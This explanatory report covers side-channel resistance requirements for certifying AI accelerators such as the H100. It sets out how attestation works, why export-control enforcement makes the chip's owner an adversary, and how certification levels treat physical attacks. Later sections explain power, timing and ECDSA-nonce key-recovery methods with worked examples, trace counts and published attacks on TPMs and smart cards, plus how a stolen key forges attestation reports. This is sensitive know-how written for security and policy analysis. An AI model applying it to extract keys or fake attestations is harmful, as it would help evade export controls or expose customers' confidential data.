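# Side-Channel Resistance Requirements for Certifying AI Accelerators

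## Background on AI chips, secret keys and security certificates

Side-channel resistance is the ability of a chip to use a secret key without revealing it through power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Makers of bank cards have worked on the problem since the 1990s. It now also arises for AI accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor (GPU), which companies use in data centres to train and run AI models. An accelerator holds its own secret key and uses it to sign reports about itself. Anyone who relies on those reports is trusting that nobody has copied the key. Governments and companies use security certificates to get some assurance of this, but certificates vary considerably in how much side-channel protection they require.

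Export controls have made the reports interesting to people other than the chip's buyer. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that once a chip had left the country, neither exporters nor officials had a reliable way of knowing who held it. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes. Non-US cloud providers that rent out its data-centre GPUs will have to prove where the hardware is, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. If a chip itself is to supply evidence of this kind, the evidence will depend on a signature made with a secret key.

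### Keys, signatures and attestation

A regulator may want to confirm that a remote machine contains a particular accelerator, running firmware (the chip's built-in software) that the manufacturer approved. A serial number can't prove this, because anyone can type one.

Each chip has a pair of mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays in the chip's root of trust, the small part that holds its identity secrets and checks its firmware. The public key can be shared safely because nobody can feasibly compute the private key from it, a condition included in the definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), since retired. The chip uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy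 protection* (2025), an international standard for products that hold keys, defines a digital signature as something that lets the recipient prove where a message came from and that nobody has altered it, and that protects against forgery by the recipient. A regulator can therefore check the chip's signature but cannot fake one, which would matter if two governments that distrust each other were both reading the chip's reports.

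The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The regulator picks a fresh random number and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip puts that number into a report, together with its identity and a digital fingerprint of its firmware, and signs the whole report with its private key.
3. The regulator checks the signature with the public key, which the manufacturer has vouched for in a signed statement of its own.
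4. The regulator compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware.

Without the random number, the chip's owner could save one good report and keep sending it for years after selling the chip or changing its firmware.

In attestation, a chip proves to a remote party what it is and what firmware it runs. The chip signs a report with a private key called the attestation key. In ISO/IEC's definition, the report can also cover configuration settings and fuse values, which are bits that the manufacturer burns permanently into the chip. The manufacturer's signed statement about the matching public key is called a certificate, and the standard warns against confusing it with the certificate that a testing programme issues for a whole product.

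The signature proves only that something holding the private key signed this random number after the regulator chose it. To conclude that this chip signed it, in the reported state, the regulator has to assume that the key exists nowhere else. If the owner has extracted a copy, an ordinary laptop can produce reports that name any firmware the owner likes and pass every check, while the genuine chip may be in another country. The regulator cannot mathematically distinguish a signature made on the laptop from one made on the chip.

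Cloud customers rely on the same mechanism. A hospital that rents an accelerator may want to keep patient records from the machine's operator. To do so, it needs a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data even from the operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that data stay encrypted in memory until the computation needs them. Before sending any records, the hospital asks for an attestation report to confirm that the protected area is real. A stolen key would let a dishonest operator fake that report too.

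### The owner as adversary

The holder of a bank card wants its key to stay secret, because a thief with a copy could spend the holder's money. Holders keep their cards close and report missing ones to the bank, which cancels them. A thief usually has one card and little time. Phones are mostly similar. CNAS gives the iPhone as an example of hardware that blocks unauthorised software and so helps to deter theft. This lock also protects owners' data, and on the whole they are better off with it, although some want to bypass it.

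An accelerator under export controls is different because its signed report gives someone else evidence about the owner. An owner who intends to break the rules has a strong incentive to extract the key that signs it.

CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre, where inspectors saw them. The chips then went to China. Even if the inspectors had also asked for signed reports from the chips, a smuggler who had extracted the keys could have used a cheap server in Malaysia to keep sending those reports after the chips had left.

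An owner of this kind has advantages that a card thief lacks. The owner can work uninterrupted for months in a proper laboratory, controls the chip's power supply, its cooling and the computer it sits in, and can make it produce one signature after another. An owner with 2,400 chips can also destroy a few for practice.

Most buyers of accelerators have no such plans, and defences that stop a casual thief are still worth having. But CNAS acknowledges that such commercial mechanisms are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. This admission has some credibility because CNAS wants governments to use these mechanisms and is asking for money to strengthen them.

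### Three ways to get at a key

Attacks on a chip differ in what the attacker touches and in what mark remains afterwards.

The mildest attack is to measure the chip's power use from outside. A chip draws slightly more or less current depending on the data it is handling. The attacker attaches a probe to the supply line, or holds a small antenna near the package, and records the signal while the chip signs. Each recording is called a trace, and with enough traces the attacker can recover the key statistically. Power use here is a side channel, a physical or timing by-product of a computation that carries information about its secrets. The attack is passive, meaning that the attacker only measures the chip as it does its normal work. The package stays intact and the chip works as before, so a later inspection finds nothing. Some timing attacks don't even require the attacker to be in the same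 building.

Dropping the supply voltage for a tiny fraction of a second is an active attack and the best-known form of fault injection. If the drop comes at the right instant, the chip makes a mistake, such as skipping the instruction that rejects unapproved firmware or, with some signature schemes, producing a faulty signature from which the attacker can calculate the key. The attacker doesn't open the chip's package but may leave marks on the circuit board, because attackers often solder wires to it or remove components. Clumsy attempts also tend to crash the chip.

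In an invasive attack, the attacker removes the casing with tools or acid, then places fine needles on the chip's internal wires or alters its circuits. This requires expensive equipment and skilled people. It leaves an obvious hole and often destroys the chip, but losing the chip matters little if the attacker already has the key.

These types of attack are not sharply separated. An attacker who removes a heat sink to bring the antenna closer is still only measuring, but has disturbed something an inspector could check. In the standards, a non-invasive attack is one that recovers secrets without physically altering the product, and side-channel attacks are the main kind. NIST's 2009 draft defined it as an attack made without direct physical contact with components inside the product's "cryptographic boundary", a perimeter set out in the product's own documentation. An attack that uses a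 wire soldered to the circuit board can therefore count as non-invasive if the boundary surrounds only the chip, but not if it includes the whole board. The draft also covered fault injection under physical security, separately from non-invasive attacks, so a product's defences against one are little evidence of its defences against the other.

### FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, firmware or software that does the cryptographic work inside a defined boundary, and it can be anything from a software library to a circuit board. According to *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), the standard binds federal agencies and those who run systems for them. It is meant to protect those agencies' information, not to police what a chip's owner does with the chip.

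The FIPS document itself contains few of the technical requirements. For those it refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in the 2012 edition, as NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains. There are eleven areas of requirements, and non-invasive security is one of them. A module receives a security level from 1 to 4 in each area, and also an overall level. NIST's 2009 draft has a plain account of the four levels. The binding text differs in detail, but the outline of physical protection has survived:

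- Level 1 requires ordinary production-grade components and no other physical protection.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings that an intruder has to break, or pick-resistant locks on covers and doors.
- Level 3 adds strong enclosures and circuits that erase the secret keys when someone opens a cover.
- Level 4 adds a complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction, along with defences against fault injection.

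The levels also assume different surroundings. NIST's draft recommended Level 1, the lowest, for places where guards, network security and administrative rules already protect the module, and Level 4 for places with no physical protection. The operator of a guarded building normally wants to keep the key secret, so a federal agency can reasonably be left to provide the physical protection that Level 1 omits. This arrangement makes much less sense if the operator is a smuggler who may want to extract the key.

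The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the US and Canadian governments run together, issues the certificates. Vendors submit their products to independent accredited laboratories for testing, and the CMVP reviews the results. The program has more than 1,000 active validated modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, last revised November 2026). Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to historical status on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, 2026).

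A certificate's overall level does not show what was tested in each area. The Go Cryptographic Module, a software library for programs in the Go language, has an active FIPS 140-3 certificate at overall Level 1. Its entry is marked "N/A" for both physical security and non-invasive security. That is reasonable for software, which has no casing to seal, but it means a module can hold a valid certificate without any test for leakage through power use. The H100 also has a certificate, number 5446, at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation. ISO/IEC cautions that conformity with its standard "is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure".

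A FIPS 140-3 laboratory checks a module against a fixed set of requirements. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, evaluators at the more demanding grades instead attack the product and rate the time, skill and equipment that a successful attack takes. Makers of bank-card chips have long put their products through such evaluations, which include side-channel attacks.

### Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and tamper response

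People often use "tamper-proof" for three different protections. Tamper evidence, such as a torn seal or a scratched coating, shows afterwards that somebody has interfered but doesn't stop them. Tamper resistance makes interference harder, as when a manufacturer buries a circuit in hard resin. In tamper response, a sensor inside the product, such as a mesh of fine wires around the circuit, detects an intrusion and the chip immediately erases its keys. *What is Tamper Evidence?*, a glossary entry from the training company Training Camp, separates the three in much the same way.

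The differences between these protections matter more when the chip's owner is the adversary. Tamper evidence works only if someone trustworthy inspects the seal, and NIST's draft expected an operator of the module to do this. With a smuggled accelerator, the operator is the suspect, and the regulator may be thousands of kilometres away. Tamper response doesn't need an honest observer, because the module erases its keys before an intruder can reach them. But all of these protections deal with physical interference, and a probe that records power use from outside the package may not physically interfere with the chip.

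The people who write certification rules and those who would rely on the certificates still have to decide whether the lower security levels, 1 and 2, should require protection against side channels. They also have to decide whether tamper evidence is enough when a chip's attestations support export controls or an international agreement on AI.

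## How an AI accelerator proves what it is

NVIDIA's H100 proves its identity through a chain of signatures that begins in the factory and ends with a report the chip signs on request. NVIDIA has published an outline of this chain but keeps most of the firmware and the hardware specifications private. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University give a more detailed account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100, read the open-source parts of the driver, and compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't watch what happens inside the chip, so part of their account is inference. It remains uncertain which part of the chip does the signing, information that would help a side-channel attacker.

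### The secret in the fuses

During manufacture, NVIDIA gives each H100 its own key pair. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a company white paper, describes how NVIDIA burns the private key, known as the device identity key, into fuses on the chip, keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. Nobody can rewrite a fuse, so the chip's identity key never changes. NVIDIA also signs a certificate for the public key to prove that it made the chip.

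Outsiders have to trust that the copies were destroyed. A US regulator may not worry much about that, but a foreign government reading reports from the same chips might.

### From power-on to running firmware

Three small processors on the H100 handle start-up and security, separately from the cores that do the AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU once it is running. The third, SEC2, checks and decrypts data that arrives from the host computer.

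The start-up sequence combines the account of Gu and colleagues with Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*:

1. On boards that have one, a separate controller made by Microchip checks the FSP's firmware. Permanent code inside the FSP then checks the same firmware again.
2. The driver on the host sends the FSP the location of a small first-stage program for the GSP, with a fingerprint of the program and NVIDIA's signature on it.
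3. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the program.
4. The program loads the GSP's main firmware, verifies it and starts it.

With secure boot, the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The signature checks use only public keys, so an attacker who records the chip's power use during a check can't learn a signing key from it.

A verifier could learn little from secure boot alone about which signed version is running, and an old version may have a known flaw. The chip therefore also performs a measured boot, recording a fingerprint of each component as it starts. An NVIDIA engineer wrote in a 2024 thread on the company's developer forum that these fingerprints are stored in hardware registers that firmware can extend with further measurements (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*).

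The engineer put SEC2 last in the boot order, after the GSP. That fits the Linux documentation, in which SEC2 has no part in starting the GSP. The documentation gives the same boot sequence for the H100 and for Blackwell, the next generation, but Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. NVIDIA may be moving functions between engines from one generation to the next, which is how Gu and colleagues interpret several such discrepancies.

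### The attestation key

The chip signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key from a fused secret mixed with measurements of certain firmware. Nertney calls the process deterministic, so the same chip with the same firmware derives the same key every time. The chip then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key's public half.

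This arrangement keeps the identity key out of routine use and ties the attestation key to particular firmware. If the owner installs a new version of the measured firmware, the next reset produces a different attestation key. Otherwise, a reset produces the same key, and an attacker can continue collecting traces of it.

### The session and the signed report

The customer's software runs on the host in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment that the server's Intel or AMD processor provides. The NVIDIA driver in that virtual machine opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices. The two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret over a line that others can read, then derive all the session's encryption keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues counted six keys for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2 and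 32 for the engines that copy data in and out. These keys last only until the next reset. Someone who stole one could read some of that session's data but couldn't impersonate the chip.

The verifier now sends its nonce, a fresh random number of at least 128 bits in NVIDIA's system. According to a user's reconstruction in another forum thread (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*), NVIDIA's management library passes the request to the driver, which then requests signed measurements from the GSP. The report contains 64 measurement records and the driver and firmware identifiers, and the chip signs it with the attestation key.

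### What the verifier checks

Five certificates link the report to NVIDIA. In order, they cover the attestation key, the chip's identity, the NVIDIA authority that provisioned the chip, the chip model and NVIDIA's root, which NVIDIA signs itself. The first two come from the GPU and the others from the driver. A malicious driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces the one it receives with its own copy. It then checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate, starting with the chip's identity certificate and working up to the root.

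If the certificates pass, the verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks whether the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. The result is one of about thirty outputs that NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists for its verifier. Finally, the verifier downloads signed files of reference measurements for the driver and firmware versions the chip reported, and compares them with the 64 records.

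A mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Some H100-generation GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, and the repair alters the measurements. NVIDIA warned customers that healthy chips were failing attestation because older drivers didn't recognise the change. A regulator who treated every failure as a violation would have accused some innocent owners.

NVIDIA runs a remote verification service, and customers can also run the checks themselves. Intel offers a service that verifies H100 and Blackwell B200 GPUs alongside its own processors (Intel, 2026). This reduces dependence on NVIDIA's servers, but the GPU's certificates still chain back to NVIDIA's root certificate.

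### How often the owner can make the chip sign

Side-channel attackers usually need many traces, so it matters which secrets the chip uses often and whether the owner can set the pace.

| Secret | How long it lasts | What the chip does with it | What triggers the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused secret | Life of the chip | Derives the attestation key | A full chip reset |
| Device identity key | Life of the chip | Signs the attestation key's certificate | Probably a full chip reset |
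| Attestation key | Until the measured firmware changes | Signs reports | A request through the driver |
| Session keys | Until the next reset | Protect data in transit | Ordinary use |

The fused secret may be the identity key itself or a separate value; Nertney's paper doesn't settle this.

The owner can trigger everything in the table. Attestation is meant for a suspicious customer, but an owner can set up a virtual machine, act as the customer and request as many reports as he likes, with nonces he chooses. NVIDIA's remote service rejects a nonce that it has recently processed for the same device, but this doesn't stop an attacker, who has no reason to send his practice reports to NVIDIA. Nertney doesn't mention any limit on how often the chip itself will sign reports.

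If each request took one second, a single chip would sign 86,400 times a day with its attestation key. If a full reset took two minutes, it would sign 720 times a day with its identity key. Both timings are assumptions, but a large gap is likely because a reset involves the whole start-up sequence. The identity key is therefore harder to measure, and it is also more valuable.

Limiting the signing rate would help, but an owner with months to spare could wait it out unless the limit was severe. A severe limit would inconvenience honest cloud operators, whose customers need a report whenever they rent a chip.

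### Which engine signs

NVIDIA's patents and engineers differ on which processor handles attestation. The patents assign it to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues conclude from them that only SEC2 can reach the identity key. A 2023 talk at GTC, NVIDIA's developer conference, assigned it to the FSP. In the forum thread, the engineer explained that the GSP's firmware has a separate attestation partition, which signs the messages. Gu and colleagues match the chip's identity certificate to the GSP's permanent boot code, which fits the engineer's explanation better than the other two.

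Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. This is reasonable if the attacker works through software. The choice could matter against an attacker with an antenna, who has to hold it over a particular spot on the package, and the two engines may have different cryptographic circuits with different protections. Keeping the engine secret probably won't delay this attacker for long, because he can scan the surface while the chip signs and see where the signal changes.

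NVIDIA has published little about whether these circuits resist measurement. Nertney's paper has a heading for side-channel attacks, but the text below it concerns the server's remote-management controller, and the next heading covers performance counters, which record how hard parts of the GPU are working. The chip restricts the controller and switches off the counters in confidential mode, but neither step affects a probe on the power supply. The paper lists "sophisticated physical attacks" first among the threats the design excludes. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which updates the paper for the newer chips, keeps that exclusion. NVIDIA does mention countermeasures against fault injection among the features of its earlier generations.

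### External root-of-trust chips

The Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware is an external root of trust, a security chip in its own package on the same board. It controls the board's flash memory, where the firmware is stored, including any updates to it. It can also sign its own reports about itself and the flash contents, which it sends over a management connection that doesn't depend on the GPU's driver.

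NVIDIA gives these controllers separate certificate chains, which also end at an NVIDIA root, and doesn't support certificates from anyone else. The chains' structure follows DICE, a Trusted Computing Group specification for building a device's identity from a hardware secret. NVIDIA says that in the switch systems linking its GB200 processors, the identity key may be in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, a standard security chip also common in PCs.

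A second signer would make more work for an attacker, as long as the verifier required both reports. But the controller's signature is better evidence about the board and its flash memory than about whether a particular GPU is still attached. A small chip with its own supply pins may also be easier to measure than an engine inside a GPU, where thousands of other circuits add noise.

### What a stolen key allows

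Suppose a cloud operator has extracted the attestation key from one H100. When a hospital's virtual machine requests a report, the operator's software intercepts the request, fills in the reference measurements that NVIDIA publishes, adds the hospital's nonce and signs the report with the extracted key. It sends the report with the chip's real certificates, so every check passes. The software also takes the GPU's place in setting up the session, so it has the session keys and can decrypt the patient records. It can pass the work to a real GPU running in ordinary mode, so the hospital gets correct results and has no reason to be suspicious.

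*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a similar attack that has already been carried out on Intel's attestation. The researchers behind the attack, called WireTap and disclosed in September 2025, obtained a signing key from an Intel processor and forged reports that Intel's own verification library accepted. They used one forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received a secret seed from it.

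A thief can forge more with an H100's identity key than with its attestation key. The attestation certificate names particular firmware, and the verifier checks that the report matches it. A thief who has only the attestation key can therefore invent the other measurements but must report that firmware, and he has to extract another key if verifiers stop accepting that version. With the identity key, he can generate an attestation key on his laptop, sign a certificate for it that names any firmware, and repeat this whenever NVIDIA releases an update. Nobody can replace the identity key, because it is in the fuses.

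### One chip or a whole product line

Each H100 has its own identity key, so breaking one chip doesn't give the attacker the keys of the others. To fake reports from all 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case, the smuggler would have needed 2,400 separate extractions. At one a day, that would have taken more than six years, although ten laboratory benches would have cut it to eight months, and attackers usually get faster with practice. Keys unique to each chip are still a considerable protection for a regulator who wants to count chips, even if the chips leak.

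They protect the hospital much less. A dishonest cloud operator needs only one stolen key to answer every customer. The customers would all receive reports with the same device identity, but they don't normally compare them. NVIDIA's verification service would receive requests from many customers about one chip, but an honestly rented chip produces the same pattern over time.

If a whole product line shared a secret, an attacker could extract it from one chip and use it against all of them. On an accelerator, the most likely shared secret is a key for decrypting firmware. NVIDIA has encrypted some firmware since its T4 GPU, to make it harder for attackers to study. If NVIDIA sends the same encrypted file to every customer, every chip must be able to obtain the same decryption key. NVIDIA hasn't published how the chips do this. An attacker who stole such a key couldn't use it to forge a report,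 but could read the firmware and look for flaws that affect every chip of that type.

An attacker who stole the private keys NVIDIA uses to sign firmware and issue certificates could do far more damage. With an issuing key, they could create identities for chips that don't exist. A chip needs only the public halves of these keys, so an attacker can't get the private halves by measuring an H100, however badly it leaks. They would have to break into NVIDIA or bribe someone there.

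### Revocation

When NVIDIA learns that someone has stolen a chip's key, it can revoke the chip's identity certificate. Verifiers that check the certificate's status with NVIDIA's server then reject any further report from that identity, even if it comes from the genuine chip. NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold, which makes its own verifier add a warning to the results. The status checks begin at the identity certificate, which suggests that NVIDIA can't revoke a single attestation key without revoking the chip's whole identity. NVIDIA could instead require newer firmware, but this doesn't help if the thief has the identity key.

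Revocation doesn't undo anything that happened before it. The operator still has the hospital's records, and a regulator who has received monthly reports from the chip can't tell which were genuine, since all of them verified correctly. Revocation also doesn't disable the chip. An H100 in ordinary mode can train a model without a valid report, so a smuggler whose key NVIDIA has revoked can keep using the chip, though he can no longer use its reports to appear compliant.

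Revocation works badly against a product-wide compromise. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate for a whole chip model, every honest owner's chips would fail attestation too. The company would be under heavy commercial pressure not to revoke it unless it could issue new identities remotely, which is difficult when keys are stored in fuses.

Verifiers also need a current revocation list. NVIDIA acknowledges that a customer who verifies reports on an isolated network may be using an outdated one. Two governments monitoring an agreement might prefer isolated verification to avoid depending on a company's server, but they would need some other way to keep the list current.

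NVIDIA also has to find out about the theft. The verifier's checks can't reveal it, and a side-channel attack may leave no mark on the chip. A smuggler might be caught using one identity in two places at once, or an inspector might visit the data centre and find the rack empty. But a careful smuggler would use each stolen key on only one server, in the country where the chip is supposed to be, so the regulator would never receive conflicting reports.

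## How keys leak through power use, electromagnetic emissions and timing

The smuggler's plan works only if he can extract a key from a working chip. Researchers have done this several times with certified security chips, sometimes using only an ordinary computer. They mostly targeted TPMs, smart cards and hardware login keys, which are similar to an accelerator's root of trust because each contains a small processor that holds a private key and uses it on request.

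### Why switching transistors leak data

Inside a chip, each bit is a voltage on a wire, high for 1 and low for 0. Transistors connect the wire to the power supply or to ground. When a bit goes from 0 to 1, charge flows from the supply onto the wire, and when it goes back to 0, the charge drains to ground. A wire that keeps its value draws almost no current. The current at any instant therefore depends partly on how many bits are changing.

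Suppose a chip clears a four-bit register, a small store for intermediate results, to 0000 before writing a new value. Writing 1111 charges four wires and writing 1000 charges one. An attacker measuring power on the supply line can estimate how many wires changed, but can't tell which ones. Attackers often use the number of 1s in a value, called its Hamming weight, as a rough prediction of power use. If the chip doesn't clear the register first, attackers instead count the bits that differ between the old value and the new one.

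A changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip picks up. The supply line carries the combined current of the whole chip, whereas a coil mostly picks up the field from the circuits beneath it, so the coil may be the better instrument on a large, busy chip.

Timing leaks usually come from the program. If the code skips a step whenever a secret bit is 0, the total time depends on the secret. Programmers can prevent this with constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the secret is. But the chip's power use still depends on which bits switch. *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) describes an attack on signatures that uses power measurements and works despite constant-time code.

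### Correlation analysis on a four-bit cipher

Noise from the rest of the chip usually hides the switching of a few bits, so attackers combine many traces. They also guess the key in small pieces, which is possible because ciphers mix the key into the data a few bits at a time.

A toy cipher with a four-bit key compares a four-bit input with the key and writes a 1 wherever the two differ. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table, taken here from the small published cipher PRESENT, and stores the entry. If the key is 1011 and the input is 0001, the comparison gives 1010, and the table turns that into 1111. The chip draws a lot of power at that moment because it is storing four 1s.

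The attacker knows the table and the inputs but not the key. The attack has four steps:

1. Run the cipher on several different inputs and record the power use each time.
2. For each of the sixteen possible keys, work out what the chip would have stored for each input, and count the 1s.
3. Calculate how closely each key's predictions correlate with the recorded power.
4. Keep the key with the highest correlation.

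With five inputs and some invented, slightly noisy measurements, the results for three of the sixteen keys are:

| Input | Measured power | 1s predicted by key 1011 | 1s predicted by key 0010 | 1s predicted by key 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 5.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0001 | 8.1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0010 | 6.8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0011 | 6.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1110 | 4.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with measured power | | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.24 |

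The right key, 1011, ranks first, but 0010 is close behind. More inputs separate them: over all sixteen, and without noise, the right key has a correlation of 1.00, while 0010 falls to 0.38 and no wrong key exceeds 0.50.

The same method works on real ciphers because it needs few guesses. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, has a key of at least sixteen bytes. A sixteen-byte key has 2^128 possible values, which is too many to try. With correlation analysis, the attacker can use one set of traces to recover each byte separately, testing 256 values per byte for a total of 4,096 guesses.

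Correlation analysis works only if the inputs vary. An attacker who could only feed 0000 into the toy cipher would learn that the stored value contains a single 1. Four of the sixteen keys fit that, and repeating the measurement wouldn't narrow them down. The need for varied inputs may give some protection to the H100's fused secret. The inputs there are firmware measurements, and the owner has few to try because the chip runs only signed firmware. Correlation analysis is therefore poorly suited to that step, although attackers have other methods.

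### How many traces an attacker needs

On a real chip, even the right key's predictions may correlate only weakly with the measurements. A common rule of thumb gives the number of traces, n, that an attacker needs:

n = 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))²

Here r is the correlation for the right guess, and z is set by the attacker's desired confidence. Setting z to 3.72 gives a 99.99% chance that the right guess correlates more strongly than any particular wrong one. A byte has 255 wrong values, so the chance that at least one of them correlates more strongly than the right guess is up to about 2.5%.

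The formula accounts for how much a measured correlation varies by chance. Half the logarithm in the formula is a standard transformation of r, which gives this random variation a variance of about 1/(n − 3). The rule assumes that a wrong guess has a true correlation of zero. The transformed correlations for the right and wrong guesses both vary by chance, so the gap between them has a variance of about 2/(n − 3). The attacker needs that gap to be z standard deviations wide, and solving for n gives the formula.

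An attacker needs about 2,750 traces if the correlation r is 0.1 and about 277,000 if it is 0.01. For small correlations the number is roughly 28/r², so cutting the correlation to a tenth makes the attacker collect a hundred times as many traces.

This gain is more useful against a thief with one evening than against an owner. At the assumed rate of one attestation report per second, an H100 would produce 277,000 signatures in a little over three days. The identity key would produce only one signature per two-minute reset, so 277,000 would take more than a year and 2,750 about four days. These figures are only a guide, because the rule assumes that the attacker has a good model of the chip's power use and knows which instant in each trace to examine.

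### Why signatures are a special case

Many security chips sign with ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number k and uses it to calculate a public number x. It then computes

s = (h + d × x) / k

where h is a fingerprint of the message and d is the private key. The chip does this arithmetic modulo a fixed number of, typically, 256 bits, meaning that it keeps only remainders. The signature consists of x and s. Cryptographers call k a nonce too, but it has nothing to do with the nonce that a verifier sends with an attestation request.

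Anyone who has the message and the signature knows h, x and s. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and k, so the signature alone doesn't reveal the private key. But if k leaks even once, an attacker can calculate the private key as d = (s × k − h) / x.

The attacker doesn't need the whole of k. Suppose timing shows that k began with eight zeros in certain signatures. For any candidate private key, the attacker can calculate what k would have been in each of them. The true key gives eight leading zeros every time. A wrong key has a 1 in 256 chance of doing so for each signature, and about a 1 in 2^256 chance of doing so for 32 signatures in a row. There are about 2^256 possible keys, so roughly 32 signatures contain enough information to identify the right one.

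Attackers could not test all those candidates, so they use lattice reduction, a mathematical technique that can find a solution in which all the unknown numbers are unusually small. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) recovered keys with 35 signatures and a few seconds of calculation when k began with eight zeros. Recovery took 78 signatures and about a minute of calculation when k began with only four.

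The attacker has to wait for such signatures to turn up by chance. One in sixteen has a k that begins with four zeros, so collecting 78 of them takes about 1,250 signatures. Only one in 256 has a k that begins with eight zeros, so the attack that relies on those needs fewer useful signatures but several times as many in total.

Chip makers already knew about this weakness. Long before the attacks described below, *Information Leakage Attacks against Smart Card Implementations*, by Römer and Seifert, described how to recover a key from a few leaked bits of k. Both worked at Infineon, whose chips were found in 2024 to leak k.

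The chip uses a new secret k each time, so an attacker can't average away the noise over many traces of the same k. That makes correlation analysis a bad fit for recovering k, but an attacker can still use it on the step where the chip multiplies the secret d, which never changes, by x, which is public and different every time. A designer therefore has to protect both k and d.

### Keys recovered through timing

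Moghimi and colleagues looked for timing leaks in the TPMs of ordinary computers. They needed no probe, because the computer's main processor has a clock fast enough to time the much slower TPM. An Intel firmware TPM, software running on a small processor in the chipset, took about 130 milliseconds to sign, or about 470 million ticks of a 3.6 GHz processor. A separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics signed about 200,000 ticks faster for each additional zero at the start of k, which suggested that its code skipped those zeros. The Intel TPM skipped them four at a time.

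| Target | Attacker's access | Signatures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics TPM | Administrator of the computer | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator of the computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user of the computer | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Client connecting over a local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

In the last case, the victim's computer was running a VPN server that used the TPM to prove its identity to each client. The attacker never logged in to the computer, but repeatedly started a connection, timed the reply and dropped the connection. The test took place on a quiet local network, and a busy or distant one would add noise to the timings.

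The STMicroelectronics chip was certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 2 and to Common Criteria EAL4+, an assurance grade on a scale that runs to 7. The Common Criteria certification used a set of TPM requirements that explicitly includes resistance to timing attacks.

Moghimi and colleagues reported their findings to Intel in February 2019. Within two weeks Intel found that its TPM contained an outdated version of its own cryptographic library, but customers didn't get a firmware update until November. The researchers notified STMicroelectronics in May, and by September the company had a corrected chip ready for them to check. STMicroelectronics also released a firmware update, according to *Not Discrete Enough* (2026), a later paper on TPM attacks.

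Also in 2019, a group led from Masaryk University found a similar leak, which they called Minerva, in the Athena IDProtect smart card. CRoCS's web page *Minerva* reports that they recovered a key from 2,100 signatures with an ordinary card reader, a laptop and a few minutes of calculation. An earlier version of the attack needed 11,000 signatures and about half an hour, according to KeyChest's *Minerva Attack and Humble Beginnings*. The paper *Minerva*, by Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, identifies the card's chip as an Atmel AT90SC with a FIPS 140-2 certificate. The group also found the leak in five software libraries.

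The vendor's response to Minerva mattered less than Intel's because the card was old. The US government had approved it for employee identity cards in 2008, and KeyChest suggests that hardly anyone was still selling it. However, CIRCL's *CVE-2019-15809* (2019), an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, also lists products from TecSec and Thales as affected.

Attack methods improve after a chip goes on sale. Jančár and colleagues reanalysed the TPM-Fail data and recovered the key with 900 signatures, where the original attack had needed about 40,000, even though the chip's leakage had not changed. If a regulator had relied on a limit of, say, 10,000 signatures per key, it would have prevented the first attack but not the second.

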